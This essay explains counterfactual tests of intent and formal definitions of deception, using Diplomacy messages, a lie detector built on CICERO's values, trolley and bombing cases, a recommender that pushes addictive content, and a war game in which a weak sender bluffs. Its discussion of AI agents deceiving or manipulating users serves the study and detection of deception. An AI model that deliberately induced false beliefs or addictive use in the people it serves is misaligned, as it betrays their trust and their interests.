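# Counterfactual reasoning as a test of intent: judging whether an agent meant to mislead

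## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Counterfactual reasoning about intent means judging why someone acted by working out what would have happened if something had been different. People apply it to messages when they suspect that the writer set out to mislead. They compare what the writer and reader each stood to gain from their actions with what each would have gained by acting differently. A lawyer who argues that a builder never meant to build the house reasons this way, and so does a board game player who wonders whether an ally's offer is a trap. In the past decade, computer scientists have expressed this reasoning as equations and tried it on negotiations between people. A sender writes the message, a receiver gets it, and an evaluator judges what the sender was trying to achieve. The evaluator can be a jury, a researcher or a computer program, but is often the receiver,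 who has to decide whether to believe the message.

### Three questions about a broken promise

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command the armies and fleets of one country on a map of Europe. Players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at the same time, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Italy told France that it would move its army from Tyrolia to Munich. France believed this lie, and lost Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany.

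We can ask three questions about Italy's message. Was it false? Did it harm France? Did Italy send it to cause that harm, either for its own sake or for something the harm would bring about?

It is harder than it looks to say whether the message was false, because it was about the future. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by promising*, argues that a promise is insincere, and so a lie, only if the speaker does not intend to do the thing or believes that he will not do it. The law professors Ayres and Klass (2006), in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, take much the same view in their draft rules for how courts should treat insincere promises. A promise normally includes a claim about what the promisor intends, and that claim is true or false when she makes it, whatever she does later. She can therefore break an honest promise if she changes her mind, or keep a dishonest one.

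France's loss from the message is the difference between what happened to France and what would have happened if France had not believed Italy. We can see only the first on the board. For the second, Wongkamjan and colleagues say that if France had seen through the promise, it could have defended Burgundy and avoided disbanding an army. If Burgundy had been doomed anyway, Italy's lie would have done France no harm there.

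Suppose the answer to both questions is yes. Germany took the two provinces and Italy did not, but the map would look the same under two different explanations of what Italy wanted. Italy may have wanted France weakened, as a favour to Germany or for some later plan of its own. Or it may have wanted only to hide where its army was really going, and foreseen that France would suffer but not cared. In the second case, France's loss was a side effect, an outcome that an agent brings about without acting for the sake of it.

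Only this last question concerns intent in the sense that matters here, which is what the sender meant the message to achieve. Whether the message was false also depends on the sender's mind, since it depends on whether Italy planned to move the army. But a plan to break a promise is different from a purpose in making it. People lie under threat, as Marsili notes, and they tell bald-faced lies that deceive nobody. The law of fraud also separates some of these matters. Under the rules that Ayres and Klass propose, a claimant has to prove that the promisor's claim was false, that she knew it was false or was reckless about it, that he justifiably relied on it, and that he suffered damage as a result. Even if he proves all this, the promisor may have had some aim other than the damage.

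Nobody can observe the aim directly. Judges in Massachusetts tell jurors, in the instruction *Intent* (2009), that it is impossible to look into a person's mind and that they may rely on actions, words and circumstances. The New Jersey Courts' model charge *State of Mind* (1993) is similar. The Massachusetts instruction also lets jurors infer that a person ordinarily intends the natural and probable consequences of what he does on purpose, unless the evidence convinces them otherwise. That inference doesn't help with Italy, because France's loss was a natural and probable consequence whether or not Italy was aiming at it.

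The legal chapter *Intention, Action and States of Mind* traces this talk of inference to a dualist picture, in which only I can observe what goes on in my mind while other people see my body move, and raises the question of whether that picture is adequate. An evaluator can mostly set that question aside, because a claim about what Italy would have done in other circumstances is a claim about conduct, and evidence from conduct can bear on it even if the dualist picture is wrong.

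According to Ayres and Klass, the breach itself never settles what the promisor originally intended. They list other signs that she did not mean to perform, such as a very short time between promise and breach, a lack of any preparation to perform, or a run of similar broken promises without excuse. They also say that if she believed keeping the promise was in her own best interest, that strongly suggests she meant to keep it. To use this last sign, an evaluator has to compare what she stood to gain by keeping her word with what she stood to gain by breaking it, and at least one of those outcomes never happened.

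### Changing one thing and recomputing

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some action or fact had been different. Counterfactuals are closely related to choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), it is hard to see how a citizen's vote for one candidate could be a choice unless the citizen could have voted for the other if they had wanted to.

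Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, uses the Kennedy assassination to separate counterfactuals from ordinary conditionals. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did. Few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. To judge the first sentence, we keep the fact that Kennedy was killed and look for another killer. To judge the second, we imagine history without Oswald's shot and leave open whether Kennedy dies. Judging whether an agent meant to mislead requires the second kind of reasoning.

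To make it exact, Pearl uses a causal model: a set of variables, some of them background conditions that the model takes as given, and an equation for each of the others that fixes its value from the rest. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, write down a small one for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever and sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. Let A be 1 if he pulls the lever and 0 if he does not. Let O₁ be 1 if the five die, and O₂ be 1 if the one man dies. The equations are

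O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A.

Suppose he pulled the lever, so that A = 1, O₁ = 0 and O₂ = 1. To find out what would have happened if he hadn't, we set A to 0, overriding whatever made him pull it, and solve the equations again, which gives O₁ = 1 and O₂ = 0. In Pearl's notation, Yₓ(u) is the value that Y takes when we replace the equation for X with the constant x and leave the background conditions u unchanged. "Holding the rest fixed" means holding the background conditions and the other equations fixed. The values downstream of the change can still vary, and the purpose of the calculation is to find them.

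The same device can distinguish a side effect from a means. In a variant called *loop*, the side track rejoins the main one ahead of the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The equation for the five then becomes O₁ = 1 − O₂. If the lever is pulled but the man somehow survives, which sets O₂ to 0, the five still live in the first version, because the trolley has gone elsewhere, but they die in *loop*. The man's death is therefore a side effect of saving them in the first version and the means of saving them in *loop*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in *loop*. Their formal account of intent starts from a related idea, that an agent intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his act made no difference to that outcome.

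When the evaluator is unsure of the background conditions, Pearl's procedure has three steps. The evaluator uses the evidence to update beliefs about the background (abduction), makes the change (action), and computes what follows (prediction).

### Ana and Ben

The rest of the argument uses a simple invented example. Ana and Ben each have an army on a shared border. Ana writes to Ben: "Withdraw your army and I will withdraw mine." They then act at the same time, so neither sees the other's move first. Ben can withdraw or stay on guard, and Ana can withdraw or attack.

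Each result has a *value* for each of them, which is the future reward an agent can expect from a situation and a set of actions. There are two versions of Ana, which differ in a single number.

| Ben | Ana | Value to Ben | Value to Tempted Ana | Value to Reliable Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| withdraws | withdraws | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| guards | withdraws | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| withdraws | attacks | 1 | 8 | 8 |
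| guards | attacks | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ben's choice depends on p, the probability he assigns to Ana keeping her word. If he withdraws, he can expect 6p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 5p. If he guards, he can expect 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p. Withdrawing is better when 1 + 5p is greater than 3 + p, so when p is above one half. At p = 0.4 he should guard (3.4 against 3), and at p = 0.8 he should withdraw (5 against 3.8).

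Ayres and Klass propose the same figure for a different purpose. They would have courts read a promise as a claim that performance is at least 50% likely, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ben's threshold is more like another quantity they discuss, the lowest probability of performance at which the deal is still a good bet for the person relying on the promise. That probability depends on the stakes. If a betrayal left Ben with −3 instead of 1, he would need to be more than 75% sure of Ana.

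A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in each situation. Tempted Ana's best policy is to attack whatever Ben does. If he withdraws, she gets 8 by attacking and 6 by withdrawing, and if he guards, she gets 3 and 2. If Ben accepts the offer and withdraws, Reliable Ana does best by keeping her word and withdrawing too, which gets her 9 instead of 8. If she expected him to stay on guard, she would rather attack. The same arithmetic as Ben's shows that she should withdraw only if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to withdraw.

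Both Anas want Ben's army gone. If Ben stays on guard, neither can get more than 3. If his army is gone, Tempted Ana gets 8 and Reliable Ana gets 9. Each therefore has good reason to send the same eight-word message, so Ben can't tell from the message which Ana he is dealing with. If he assumes that Ana follows her own interest and that Reliable Ana expects him to accept, then p is the probability that she is the reliable one.

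Now suppose that Ana is Tempted Ana, that Ben withdraws, and that she attacks. He ends up with 1 and she with 8. An evaluator can ask two counterfactual questions here, and they are easy to confuse. If Ana had kept her word, Ben's move would be the same, because he made it without seeing hers, and each would have 6. If Ana had never written, the evaluator must also work out what Ben would have done. Suppose he would have guarded if he had heard nothing. Ana still attacks, and each gets 3. So breaking the promise left Ben 5 worse off and Ana 2 better off, while sending it left Ben 2 worse off and Ana 5 better off.

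The second calculation assumed we know what Ben would have done if Ana had stayed silent. Pearl's first step is needed when we are unsure. Suppose Ben could be one of three types, all equally likely beforehand: a wary one who guards whatever Ana writes, a persuadable one who withdraws only if she writes, and a trusting one who withdraws regardless. Ben withdrew, which rules out the wary type and leaves the other two equally likely. Without the message, the persuadable Ben guards and both players get 3, while the trusting Ben still withdraws, so he gets 1 and Ana gets 8. The averages are 2 for Ben and 5.5 for Ana, so the message lowered Ben's expected payoff by only 1 and raised Ana's by 2.5. Although the table and the events are unchanged, the estimated effect of the message has halved because the evaluator is less sure what Ben would have done.

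The label "Tempted" indicates that a sender has a motive to deceive, but it does not establish intent, because people do not act on every motive they have. Wongkamjan and colleagues report a message in which Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia if Russia kept its Baltic fleet defending Sweden. Betraying Russia would have brought Germany a short-term gain, and their detector flagged the offer as a lie, but Germany kept its word. Perhaps the Russian alliance was worth more to Germany over the following turns than any immediate gain, or perhaps the player preferred to be honest.

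In a real game the evaluator has no table to consult, so Wongkamjan and colleagues built a program for Diplomacy that works from the message in several steps. It first extracts the *proposed actions* from the *message*, both what the sender asks the receiver to do and what the sender promises in return. In Ana's message these are two withdrawals; "you can trust me" contains no action to extract. The program then considers the *alternatives*, the things each side might do instead, such as Ben staying on guard or Ana attacking. It draws the receiver's alternative from the policy of CICERO, an AI agent trained to play Diplomacy at a human level. It takes *values* for the different combinations of actions from CICERO's value function, written u_i(a_i, a_−i, s), which is a learned estimate of the future reward to player i if i does a_i and everyone else does a_−i in situation s. Finally, a classifier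 makes the *judgement*, using the wording of the message and the differences between those values to label the message a lie or not. The classifier was trained on messages that the players themselves had marked as lies or truths.

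## The counterfactual test for intent

A classifier trained on players' own labels can learn which offers tend to be lies without anyone defining intent. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define it, and much of their work relies on a counterfactual test. If some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had the outcome been certain to happen anyway, then she acted in order to bring the outcome about.

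*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the test with Alice, who waters her plants so that they grow. If the plants were sure to grow without her, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. He would still want the fire if her car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurance company were going to pay him anyway. So he intends the payment but not the damage to the car.

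A test for intent has to be counterfactual because the effects of an act usually occur together. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of inferring what an action is for. Someone who practises sport loses weight, gets fit, lives longer and wins medals, and even if we knew exactly what causes what, we couldn't tell which of these effects she wanted. Compagno proposes interfering with one effect and watching whether the behaviour changes. If athletes train just as much after being barred from competitions, they weren't training for the medals.

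### The test of failure

Lawyers and philosophers drew this distinction long before anyone wrote it as an equation. Duff argues in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* that an intended effect gives the agent at least part of her reason for acting, and that her action has at least partly failed if the effect doesn't happen. He discusses a Mr Barrett, who set off a bomb at a prison wall to free some Fenian friends. The blast killed twelve neighbours, and a court convicted him of murder because he must have realised that deaths were likely. But he was trying to make a hole in the wall, and the bombing would have been just as successful if nobody had died. Duff also describes a man so desperate to leave London that he boards the first plane he finds, which is going to Manchester. His plan wouldn't fail if the plane landed at Luton instead, so he doesn't intend to go to Manchester, even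 though he knows the plane is going there.

In Duff's test, we suppose that the outcome does not happen and judge whether the agent has failed. The test we started with supposes instead that the outcome will happen whatever she does, and we judge whether she still has any reason to act. Both tests imply that Barrett did not intend the neighbours' deaths. If the neighbours had been going to die that day whatever he did, he would still have needed a bomb to free his friends.

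Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* describes the best-known pair of cases, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Two pilots both mean to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill children and terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that the children will die as a result. If the children were going to die anyway, Strategic Bomber would still need to bomb the plant, but Terror Bomber would not need to bomb the school. Philosophers often use the pair to argue about whether it is worse to kill as a means than as a side effect. In a passage quoted by Information Philosopher, Bratman says that his main interest is the "commonsense psychology" underneath that moral question. An evaluator of messages can likewise ask what a sender intended without settling how wrong it was.

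According to Bumpus's *Aiming and Intending* (2000), Bennett proposed a counterfactual criterion in *Morality and Consequences* (1980) as the most promising account of intending something as a means, but argued that even this account was problematic. Bennett later gave it up as an analysis of the concept, but still considered the counterfactual question the best hope of distinguishing a terror bomber from a strategic bomber. This more modest use of the test is probably the right one for an evaluator, who needs a question that sorts most cases correctly and some idea of where it goes wrong.

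### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn the question into a calculation. Their agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be (a causal model together with its background conditions) and a utility to each complete description of how things turn out. Utility here corresponds to value in Ana and Ben's table. We can use these probabilities and utilities to calculate the utility an agent expects from an action, and the utility she would expect if someone intervened to hold part of the outcome fixed.

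The test begins with the action itself. An agent intended an action if she did it, could have done something else, and expected at least as much utility from it as from any alternative. Someone who has an epileptic seizure could not have done otherwise, so he did not intend it. A person who acts with a gun to his head intended what he did if we count "refuse and be shot" among his options, but not if we leave it out, because then he had no choice. The same applies to the people who lie under threat in Marsili's discussion of promises. The third condition is strict enough that a player who picks a move she expects to be worse than another did not, on this definition, intend that move.

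Most of the work goes into the next definition, which says what it takes to act *for the sake of* something. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables O if there is some set O′ containing O that meets two conditions. The first is

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ as it would be under a).

EU(a) is the utility she expects from doing *a*. The right-hand side is the highest utility she could expect from another action a′ if everything in O′ still turned out as it would have under *a*. The maximum is taken over the *reference set*, the alternatives with which the evaluator compares *a*. So the inequality holds if at least one alternative would be as good as what she did, provided the outcomes in O′ were the same either way. The second condition is that O′ is *minimal*, meaning that no smaller subset of O′ satisfies the inequality.

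Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a murder example to explain the need for the larger set and the second condition. Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance, and Louis plants a bomb where Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. In the first version, Louis gets 100 units of utility from Rufus's death and none from Sibella's. In the second, he gets 50 from each. (We leave out the 200 he loses if he goes to jail.) Planting the bomb is worth 100 to him in both versions. The table gives the value of *not* planting it when one or both deaths are certain to happen anyway.

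| Deaths certain without the bomb | Value of not planting if only Rufus's death pays | Value of not planting if each death pays |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| both | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, Louis has no reason to plant the bomb once Rufus's death is certain, so he intends to kill Rufus. The last row, which adds Sibella's death, also reaches 100 and passes the inequality. But the test does not count her death as intended, because it requires a minimal set and Rufus's death is enough by itself. Without the minimality condition, an evaluator could add any side effect to an agent's real aim and call both intended.

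The second version shows why we need the larger set. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to get 50 for Sibella's death, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it for Rufus's. If we test each death separately, he appears to intend neither, which is absurd. He loses his reason to act only when both deaths are certain. The smallest set that passes the test therefore contains both deaths, and he intends to affect each of them.

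The definition so far covers which variables an agent intended to affect, but not which outcomes she intended. Suppose a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer because nothing else can save him, and the patient dies. The doctor meant to affect whether the patient lived, but he didn't mean him to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a last definition, under which an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome if she intends to affect the variable, she thinks her action could lead to that outcome, and no other outcome she thinks possible has a higher expected utility. The doctor intended a cure, although he didn't get one. An evaluator of messages also needs to recognize intended outcomes that didn't happen, because a lie that nobody believes can have the same purpose as a lie that works.

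Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are less sure about long shots. It sounds odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, and they suggest that "hopes" is the better word. They add that once we talk of hopes, we might count every reasonably good outcome, not only the best one.

### Outcomes the agent believes she can influence

Ward and colleagues build on these definitions but object to the last one. Their running example is a recommender system that gets a utility of 1 if the user watches what it recommends and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system can infer which. It can recommend comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive, but watches a comedy or drama only if it matches their preference. The system therefore has two best policies, to match the preference or to always recommend addictive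 content, and either one gets a utility of 1 every time.

Now suppose that users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which gives the program even more reward, and that nothing the program shows can put them to sleep. Since a sleeping user is the best outcome the program could get, the "no better outcome" condition implies that the program intends it. Ward and colleagues object that the condition wrongly implies both that the program intends an outcome it can't influence and that it doesn't intend the ordinary watching that is the reason for its policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remark about hopes would partly fix the second mistake, because ordinary watching is a reasonably good outcome, but it wouldn't fix the first, because a sleeping user is a good outcome too.

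Ward and colleagues' solution is to stop fixing an outcome everywhere at once. Their *contextual intervention* fixes a variable in some background settings and leaves it to run normally in the others. They also replace the single action with a policy. An agent who follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y as it would be under π in the settings W],

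for some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set. Y is a set of variables that includes the one in question, and W lists, for each variable in Y, the settings in which we fix it. The actual setting has to be among those listed for the outcome we are asking about. The minimality condition now covers both. An evaluator may not fix any variable she doesn't need to, or fix it in any setting where she doesn't need to.

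The test can handle the surgeon's case without a separate rule about best outcomes. Suppose the operation works in three settings out of ten, a cure is worth 1, and the patient is certain to die without the operation. Operating is then worth 0.3 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the patient were guaranteed to survive in the three settings where the operation would have worked, doing nothing would also be worth 0.3. The other seven settings don't affect the comparison, because the patient dies in them whatever the surgeon does. So the surgeon intentionally causes survival where it happens, but doesn't intentionally cause death where that happens.

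According to Ward and colleagues, a recommender that shows everyone addictive content intentionally causes users to watch, because any alternative would be just as good if users were certain to watch anyway. Suppose the alternative is to show everyone comedy, which earns 0.5. It would earn 1 if drama lovers were certain to watch too, so the program chose addictive content over comedy in order to keep the drama lovers. But if the alternative is to match each user's preference, that policy already earns 1 without assuming that anyone is certain to watch. Keeping people watching therefore can't explain why the program chose addictive content over matching. So what we can infer about the program's purpose depends partly on which alternatives are in the reference set.

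Ward and colleagues then prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, her decision is an actual cause of that outcome in her own model of the world. It follows that an agent can't intentionally cause what she doesn't believe she can influence. To see why, suppose the list included a setting where the outcome would be the same whichever policy she followed. Fixing the outcome in that setting would change nothing, so we could remove the setting and the inequality would still hold. But the list is minimal, which means no setting can be removed this way, so it can't include such a setting.

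This is a good result, because someone can want an outcome without intending it. *Intention in Action*, an earlier chapter of Duff's book, describes a man who takes his afternoon walk, thinking how much he wants to meet Pat, and meets her. He had no idea that she might be on that path, so he did not walk there in order to meet her. An agent can still intend an unlikely outcome, provided that they act because they have at least a small chance of influencing it.

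An evaluator who knows more than the agent must still judge intent by what the agent believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith. Jones doesn't know that a man named Black was standing by to persuade him to shoot Smith if he hadn't used the poison. If Black was sure to succeed, Smith's death was certain anyway, but Jones still intended it because he didn't know that. Their account of blame depends on how far an action changed the chances of the outcome, so an evaluator who is certain about Black would find Jones not blameworthy for the death at all, even though he meant to kill.

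### Foreseen side effects

Both accounts capture what lawyers call *direct* intent, which covers only what the agent was trying to achieve. Criminal law often counts more than this as intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) uses an example from the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off.

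Ashton gives the owner a utility of 100 for the insurance payment, 1 for spending the day shopping instead, and some negative number k for the deaths. If the plan works, the bomb is worth 100 + k to him. If the insurers were going to pay anyway, he would go shopping instead and get 101, so by this test he intends the payment. If the passengers were going to die anyway, shopping would be worth only 1 + k and he would still plant the bomb, so the test supports his claim that he didn't intend to kill anybody.

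Few people would let him off for that, and the law doesn't. Bentham called such consequences *obliquely* intentional, because the agent foresaw them but did not act to bring them about. In England and Wales, oblique intent can be enough for murder. Judges tell juries that they may not infer intent unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant knew it. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, has a separate category for someone who acts "knowingly", aware that a result is practically certain. Ashton argues that the law needs some such category because otherwise anyone accused of a serious crime could name some other goal and call the crime a side effect.

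His definition starts from an agent who directly intends one outcome. She obliquely intends a second outcome if its probability is above some threshold C, either given her action or given both her action and the success of her plan. The second condition means that the owner isn't excused because his bomb is unreliable. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably live, so the first condition isn't met. But the second is met, because if the owner gets his insurance money, the plane has exploded and everyone on it is dead.

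The evaluator needs the agent's utilities only to find out what she directly intended, and after that needs only probabilities, which makes the definition easier to apply. The definition is also much too broad to measure guilt. As Ashton admits, it implies that the owner also obliquely intends not to go shopping. A surgeon who cuts a patient open is sure to cause harm, and Ashton relies on doctrines outside the theory of intent to excuse the surgeon.

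Duff draws the boundary differently. On his view, people bring about intentionally what they act for, together with the foreseen side effects that gave them a reason *not* to act. If I cross a snowy lawn knowing that I will leave footprints, I don't intend the footprints, and normally it would be odd even to say that I make them intentionally. But if there was a reason to leave the snow alone, I do make them intentionally, and somebody can ask me to explain myself. This test excludes the shopping example and still covers the passengers, but the evaluator now has to decide what counts as a reason against an action, which she can't calculate from the agent's utilities.

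### Overlapping reasons and inseparable outcomes

The simplest form of the test gives the wrong answer when an agent has more reasons than she needs. Louis's second motive is one example. Ashton gives another, in which the plane's owner has two insurance policies and would like both to pay, but would plant the bomb for either. If the policies are considered one at a time, he seems to intend neither payment, because he would still plant the bomb for the other. The usual reply, built into the definitions, is to look for a larger set of outcomes and then prune it. Ashton also mentions grouping together events that have the same causes and that the agent likes or dislikes alike.

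An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 6. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would still give for the other two. If two were guaranteed, the third would not be worth the money. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set, so she intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but this is a side effect because it belongs to no minimal set.

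I think the reply works, though not everyone would draw the line where it does. Suppose that Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth 5, and that planting the bomb is worth the effort only if he gains more than 10. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would stay at home, because Sibella's death alone wouldn't be worth the effort. So Rufus's death is a minimal set by itself, and Sibella's death counts as a side effect even though Louis would be glad of it. If her death were worth 15 to him instead, he would intend to kill them both. This is defensible, since people do welcome side effects that they wouldn't have acted to bring about. But it means a small change in effort can alter what a person intends.

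A harder objection is that some outcomes are too close to separate. In the *loop* version of the trolley problem, the trolley stops because it hits the man on the side track. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether their definition counts his death as intended depends on how we set up the model. If "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are separate variables, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If the model has one variable for both, the bystander intends his death. Terror Bomber could similarly argue that he needed the children only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrendered, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had been hiding in a shelter.

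Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intent depends on the model. They consider a single variable for hitting and killing the man appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting him without killing him. Sometimes the model needs an extra variable instead. In their example, a student studies to get good grades and a job, and the grades guarantee the job. If she were certain to get the grades, she would get the job as well, so by the test she intends only the grades. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment the grades give her corrects the result, so that she counts as intending the job too.

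This makes the test less mechanical than it looks, because an evaluator who splits outcomes finely enough can excuse almost anyone. Oblique intent limits this problem, since the bystander knows the man will die and Terror Bomber knows the children will, whatever they claim to have been aiming at. But it depends on what they knew, not on what they were trying to do.

Ashton raises one more difficulty. To run the test, we have to put a value on situations that may make no sense, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. We can't apply the definition without deciding whether the owner gets his 100 in that situation, and nothing in the story tells us. This is a real worry for the plane, but much less of one for a message like Ana's, since Ben might well have withdrawn without hearing from her.

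### What Ana intends

Suppose writing to Ben lowers Ana's payoff by 0.1. As before, he withdraws if she writes and stays on guard if she doesn't. Either version of Ana gets 3 if she doesn't write, because she attacks while he is on guard.

| | Sends the message | Stays silent | Stays silent, with Ben certain to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted Ana | 7.9 | 3 | 8 |
| Reliable Ana | 8.9 | 3 | 9 |

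Tempted Ana and Reliable Ana both do much better by writing than by staying silent. But if Ben were certain to withdraw anyway, both would do slightly better by staying silent. No smaller set of outcomes would make silence as good as writing, because silence is worth only 3 when nothing is fixed. So both Anas intend Ben to withdraw. The definition would give the same answer if writing took no effort, since it only requires the alternative to be as good. Because writing does take effort, each Ana would stop writing if she knew Ben was going to withdraw, and an observer could see this. Ward and colleagues' second definition relies on such changes in behaviour, though it matches the first only for an agent who adapts perfectly.

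If Ana isn't sure how Ben will react, whether she intentionally causes his withdrawal can depend on his type. Suppose she thinks the wary, persuadable and trusting Bens from earlier are equally likely, and only the persuadable one changes his move because she writes. For Tempted Ana, the message is then worth about 6.2 and silence about 4.7. If the persuadable Ben alone were guaranteed to withdraw even without a message, silence would be worth about 6.3, more than the message, so his is the only setting on the list. She intentionally causes Ben to withdraw only if he is persuadable. An evaluator who has seen Ben withdraw, and still thinks the persuadable and trusting types equally likely, can be sure that she wrote to make him withdraw, but only 50% sure that her message caused it.

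The same test shows whether Tempted Ana is aiming at Ben's loss. He ends up with 1 when she attacks, instead of the 3 he would have had on guard. Suppose he were going to lose as much through some misfortune while his army stayed on the border. Ana would still get only 3 from silence, so she would still write. Her aim is the empty border, and the harm to Ben is a side effect. A spiteful Ana, whose 8 came entirely from watching Ben lose, would have no reason to write if his loss were already certain. In Italy's case, we could not tell from the board whether it would still have made its false promise about Munich if France had been going to lose Burgundy and Marseilles anyway.

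Oblique intent separates our two Anas, but only by the harm they knowingly do. Tempted Ana knows that Ben will be worse off if he accepts her offer, so on Ashton's definition she obliquely intends his loss. Reliable Ana knows that he will get 6 instead of 3. Harm is a poor guide to deceit, because an honest message can leave its reader worse off and a lie may not. The test for direct intent doesn't separate them at all. Both Anas write to get Ben's army off the border, so the result is the same whether Ana is telling him the truth or tricking him.

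## What makes a message deceptive

Ben leaves the border only if he thinks Ana is more than 50% likely to withdraw too, so her message can get him to leave only by changing what he believes. We can apply the test for intent to that belief as well as to his move. If Ben were certain to believe that Ana would withdraw, whether or not she wrote, he would leave the border anyway, and either version of Ana would save 0.1 by staying silent. So Tempted Ana and Reliable Ana both intend Ben to believe that she will withdraw.

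Reliable Ana and Tempted Ana both want Ben to believe that they plan to withdraw, but only Reliable Ana believes it herself. She expects Ben to accept her offer, so she does plan to withdraw. Tempted Ana plans to attack, so she wants Ben to believe something she knows is false.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a definition by the philosopher Thomas Carson, in which to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. In two of their examples, someone causes a false belief without deceiving anybody under this definition. In the first, one submarine honestly tells another where a minefield is, but noise garbles the signal and the receiver gets the location wrong. The sender wanted to influence where the other submarine went, but did not intend the mistake. In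 the second, a tennis umpire calls a ball in when it was out. He meant the player to believe the call, but he believed it too.

The sender only has to lack the belief that the claim is true; he doesn't have to believe that it is false. A car dealer may not know whether a car has been in a crash. If he assures the buyer that it hasn't, and it has, he deceives her.

As with lying, whether a promise is deceptive depends on what the sender planned when making it. If Reliable Ana later changes her mind and attacks, she has not deceived Ben, because she shared his belief when she wrote. If Tempted Ana loses her nerve and withdraws, Ben was right about what she would do, but she still deceived him about what she was planning.

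### The war game

Ward and colleagues state the definition using a *structural causal game*, a causal model like Pearl's in which some variables are the agents' decisions and others are their utilities. Their main example is a war game. The sender's army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. She knows which it is, and either defends or retreats. The receiver sees her move but not the strength of her army, and decides whether to attack. He gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. She gets 2 if he doesn't attack, plus 1 if she defends with a strong army or retreats with a weak one.

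| Army | Sender's move | Value to sender if he attacks | Value to sender if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | defends | 1 | 3 |
| strong | retreats | 0 | 2 |
| weak | defends | 0 | 2 |
| weak | retreats | 1 | 3 |

The game has an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, the sender always defends and the receiver attacks only if she retreats. Seeing her defend tells him nothing about her army, because she would defend with either kind. His expected payoff is 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so he holds back. With a weak army, she gets 2 by defending but would get 1 by retreating, because he would attack.

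To show that the weak sender's defence is deceptive, we first need to show that she defends in order to prevent an attack. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, compare her policy with an honest one, defending when strong and retreating when weak. Given how the receiver behaves, always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 to her, and honesty is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If he were certain not to attack, honesty would be worth 3, because she could retreat in peace when weak. Honesty would then be the better policy, so she always defends in order to stop him attacking. The guarantee of peace is needed only when she is weak, since he leaves a strong sender alone under either policy. By the test in the last section, she therefore intentionally prevents an attack only when she is weak.

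The receiver must also have a false belief. Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour. An agent believes something if he acts as though he knew it was true, and would have acted differently had he known it was false. The receiver never attacks, just as he wouldn't if he knew the army was strong, but he would attack if he knew it was weak. So he believes the army is strong, and that belief is false when the army is weak.

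Finally, the sender must not share the receiver's belief. She doesn't, because she can see that her army is weak, but Ward and colleagues infer this from her behaviour instead. She defends whatever the strength of her army, so her behaviour doesn't respond to it, and they conclude that she does not believe that it is strong. By the same reasoning, a sender who can see that her army *is* strong doesn't believe that either. This doesn't affect the result here, because the receiver is right about strong armies. But it is a weakness of inferring beliefs from behaviour, and Ward and colleagues admit that behaviour may not be enough to identify what an agent believes or intends. An evaluator has more evidence of what Ana believes, because the two versions of her send the same message but then make different moves.

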